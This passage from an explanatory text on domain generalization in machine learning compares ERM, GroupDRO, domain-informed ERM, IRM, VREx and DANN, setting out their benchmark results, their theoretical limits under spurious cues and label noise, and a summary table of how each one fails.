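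GroupDRO has no advantage over ERM if the network memorizes the training data, since the loss is then close to zero in every group. With standard settings on CelebA, both methods scored 41.1% on the worst test group. A much stronger penalty on large network weights prevented memorization, and GroupDRO then reached 86.7%, while ERM fell to 37.8%. Small groups still overfit more than large ones, so Sagawa and colleagues added a term to each group's loss that is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

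Adjusting the weights during training matters most on MultiNLI. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, GroupDRO, which adjusts them, scored 77.7%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 64.8% for group reweighting with fixed weights. They suggest that the fixed weights overemphasized a rare group at the expense of the others.

### Giving the classifier domain information

All of these methods produce a classifier that makes the same prediction for the same input in every domain. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Generalization* that this is too restrictive when the labelling rule differs between domains. Their domain-informed ERM pools the data as usual, but gives the classifier a description of the domain with each input, in both training and testing. The description can be text or a sample of unlabelled examples from the domain.

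Suppose 80% of younger raters but only 30% of older raters label a sentence positive rather than negative. If the two groups are the same size, 55% of all raters label it positive. The best classifier that ignores age predicts "positive" for everyone and is wrong 45% of the time. A classifier that is given the rater's age group predicts "positive" for younger raters and "negative" for older ones, and is wrong 25% of the time.

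Zhu and colleagues prove limits on this gain. Let the margin be the difference in probability between the two most likely labels, given the input and the domain description. For the best possible classifiers of each kind,

average of (margin × disagreement) ≤ pooled error − informed error ≤ rate of disagreement,

where disagreement is 1 if the two classifiers predict different labels and 0 otherwise. In the example, they disagree only about the older raters, who make up half of the cases and have a margin of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The gain is therefore between 20% and 50%, and its actual value is 20%. If the classifiers never disagree, domain information can't reduce the error.

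The same reasoning applies to Colored MNIST. Shape and colour indicate the same label in 70% and 65% of the images in the two training domains, but in only 30% of test images. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in every domain, so if colour matches it in a fraction c of images, shape and colour agree in 0.25 + 0.5c of them. Agreement of 30% therefore implies that c is 10%. Anyone who knows the 75% figure can thus tell from unlabelled test images that colour has reversed. A classifier that used this information could predict the opposite of what colour indicates and reach 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for shape alone. DANN penalizes this difference in agreement between domains. In practice, a network would have to extrapolate from two training domains whose agreement rates differ by only five points, and it may not learn to do so.

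Zhu and colleagues' largest gain came from predicting how individual people rate the sentiment of a sentence on a five-point scale. BERT trained on pooled data reached 49.1% accuracy, and CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO did no better. Adding twelve facts about the rater, such as age, income and politics, raised accuracy to 90.5%. A gain fits the theory, but one this large is surprising because people with similar profiles can still disagree. The twelve facts together are also detailed enough to single out many individuals. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

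The gain was much smaller on Amazon reviews, where the task was to predict the star ratings given by reviewers who were not in the training data. Adding 20 other reviews by the same person raised average accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%, and accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile from 55.1% to 56.4%. The margin of error for the pooled average was 1.1 points, so the improvement could be mostly noise. Still, if a person's writing style predicts how generously they rate, hiding the reviewer's identity from the classifier would remove useful information.

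On PACS, a single labelling rule should fit every style, because a dog has the same label in a photograph as in a sketch. Zhu and colleagues froze image encoders from three families of pretrained models. They then trained linear classifiers on the encoders' features, with and without a short description such as "a pencil sketch". DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images without labels.

| Accuracy on the hidden style | Small encoder, pooled | Small encoder, informed | Large encoder, pooled | Large encoder, informed |
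| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 95.0% | 95.4% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| DINOv2 | 87.6% | 89.0% | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| DINOv3 | 91.7% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 96.2% |

The gain vanished with the large CLIP encoder and shrank with the other two. Small gains are possible even when one rule fits every domain, because a restricted classifier may not be able to represent that rule. The classifier here is linear, so the description can only shift each class's score by an amount that is the same for every image of a style. Better features leave less for this shift to correct.

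Zhu and colleagues think this explains why ERM is so hard to beat, since most benchmarks consist of images for which one labelling rule works in every domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already noted this about DomainBed.

### Reversed cues and noisy labels

ERM keeps every predictive feature, which is a weakness when the strongest feature's correlation with the label reverses at test time. Its accuracy is 10% on Colored MNIST and 0% on Dominoes, far worse than guessing. The techniques in ERM++ are unlikely to help, because ERM++ sets the training length using data from the training domains, where relying on that feature raises accuracy.

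In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) show that wrong labels make the problem worse. They consider a linear classifier with enough irrelevant features to memorize any training example. Let γ be the fraction of examples in which the spurious feature matches the true label, and η the fraction of labels that are wrong.

1. A classifier based on the stable feature has to memorize only the wrongly labelled examples, a fraction η.
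2. A classifier based on the spurious feature has to memorize every example where that feature contradicts the given label, a fraction (1 − γ)(1 − η) + γη.
3. The difference is (1 − γ)(1 − 2η). This is the extra memorization that makes the spurious solution costly.

With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.95, the spurious solution requires memorizing 50 more examples than the stable one if all labels are right, but only 25 more if a quarter are wrong. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights. If the spurious feature is easier to learn, a smaller difference in memorization makes gradient descent more likely to reach the spurious solution. More data increases the difference again.

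IRM resists memorization because its penalty can reverse the gradient. If the model assigns a probability of 73% to an example's given label, ERM would raise that probability further. With a penalty weight of 100, IRM's gradient for this single example is about 13 times as strong as ERM's and would lower the probability instead. VREx has a similar property.

In Qiao and Low's experiments on Colored MNIST, ERM was competitive when almost no labels were wrong. As the share of wrong labels rose towards the usual 25%, IRM and VREx did much better than ERM. They did not reliably outperform it on real images. Each cell in the next table gives worst-group accuracy, first with the original labels and then with 10% of the labels changed. The domains are either the four groups or two mixtures of those groups.

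| Method | Waterbirds, groups | Waterbirds, mixtures | CelebA, groups | CelebA, mixtures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 86.7% → 61.4% | 81.5% → 64.6% | 88.1% → 63.1% | 71.7% → 65.4% |
| IRM | 87.0% → 58.8% | 78.5% → 63.3% | 88.0% → 59.3% | 75.4% → 62.4% |
| VREx | 87.4% → 59.2% | 78.3% → 66.6% | 89.3% → 60.2% | 73.9% → 69.9% |
| GroupDRO | 84.9% → 61.9% | 82.6% → 65.6% | 87.6% → 63.0% | 71.9% → 61.7% |

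With noisy labels, VREx beat ERM on both sets of mixtures but did worse than ERM when the groups were the domains. IRM lost to ERM in all four cases. The mixtures differ by less than two points in the strength of the cue, compared with ten in Colored MNIST, so they provide little evidence that the cue is unstable, which IRM and VREx rely on. On PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, Mixup handled the noise best, with ERM close behind. Qiao and Low suggest that pretrained networks need fewer training steps and so memorize less. None of these methods uses a discriminator, so the results don't show how DANN or CDANN would handle label noise.

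### Labels, mechanisms and failures

All the methods below need class labels for the training data. The second column lists what else they need.

| Method | Additional labels or information | Mechanism | Known failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM++ | None | Fits the pooled data while staying close to a good pretrained network | A strong cue reverses at test |
| DFR | Group labels for a small balanced set | Gives spurious features less weight in the last layer | The features mix the stable and spurious cues |
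| Group reweighting or subsampling | Group labels in training and validation data | Stops the attribute from predicting the label in training | Fixed weights can overemphasize a rare group, as on MultiNLI |
| GroupDRO | Group labels in training and validation data | Gives more weight to groups with high loss | The network memorizes the training data |
| Domain-informed ERM | A description or unlabelled sample of every domain, including the test domain | Lets the prediction rule vary with the domain | No gain if one rule fits all domains and the classifier can represent it |
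| IRM and VREx | Domain labels in training | Penalize solutions that work less well in some domains than in others | The training domains hardly differ in the strength of the cue |
| DANN | Domain labels in training | Removes features that reveal the domain | Class proportions differ, or the cue is equally common in every domain |
| CDANN | Domain labels in training | Removes features that reveal the domain within a class | The signal within a batch is faint, or the mix of examples within a class differs |
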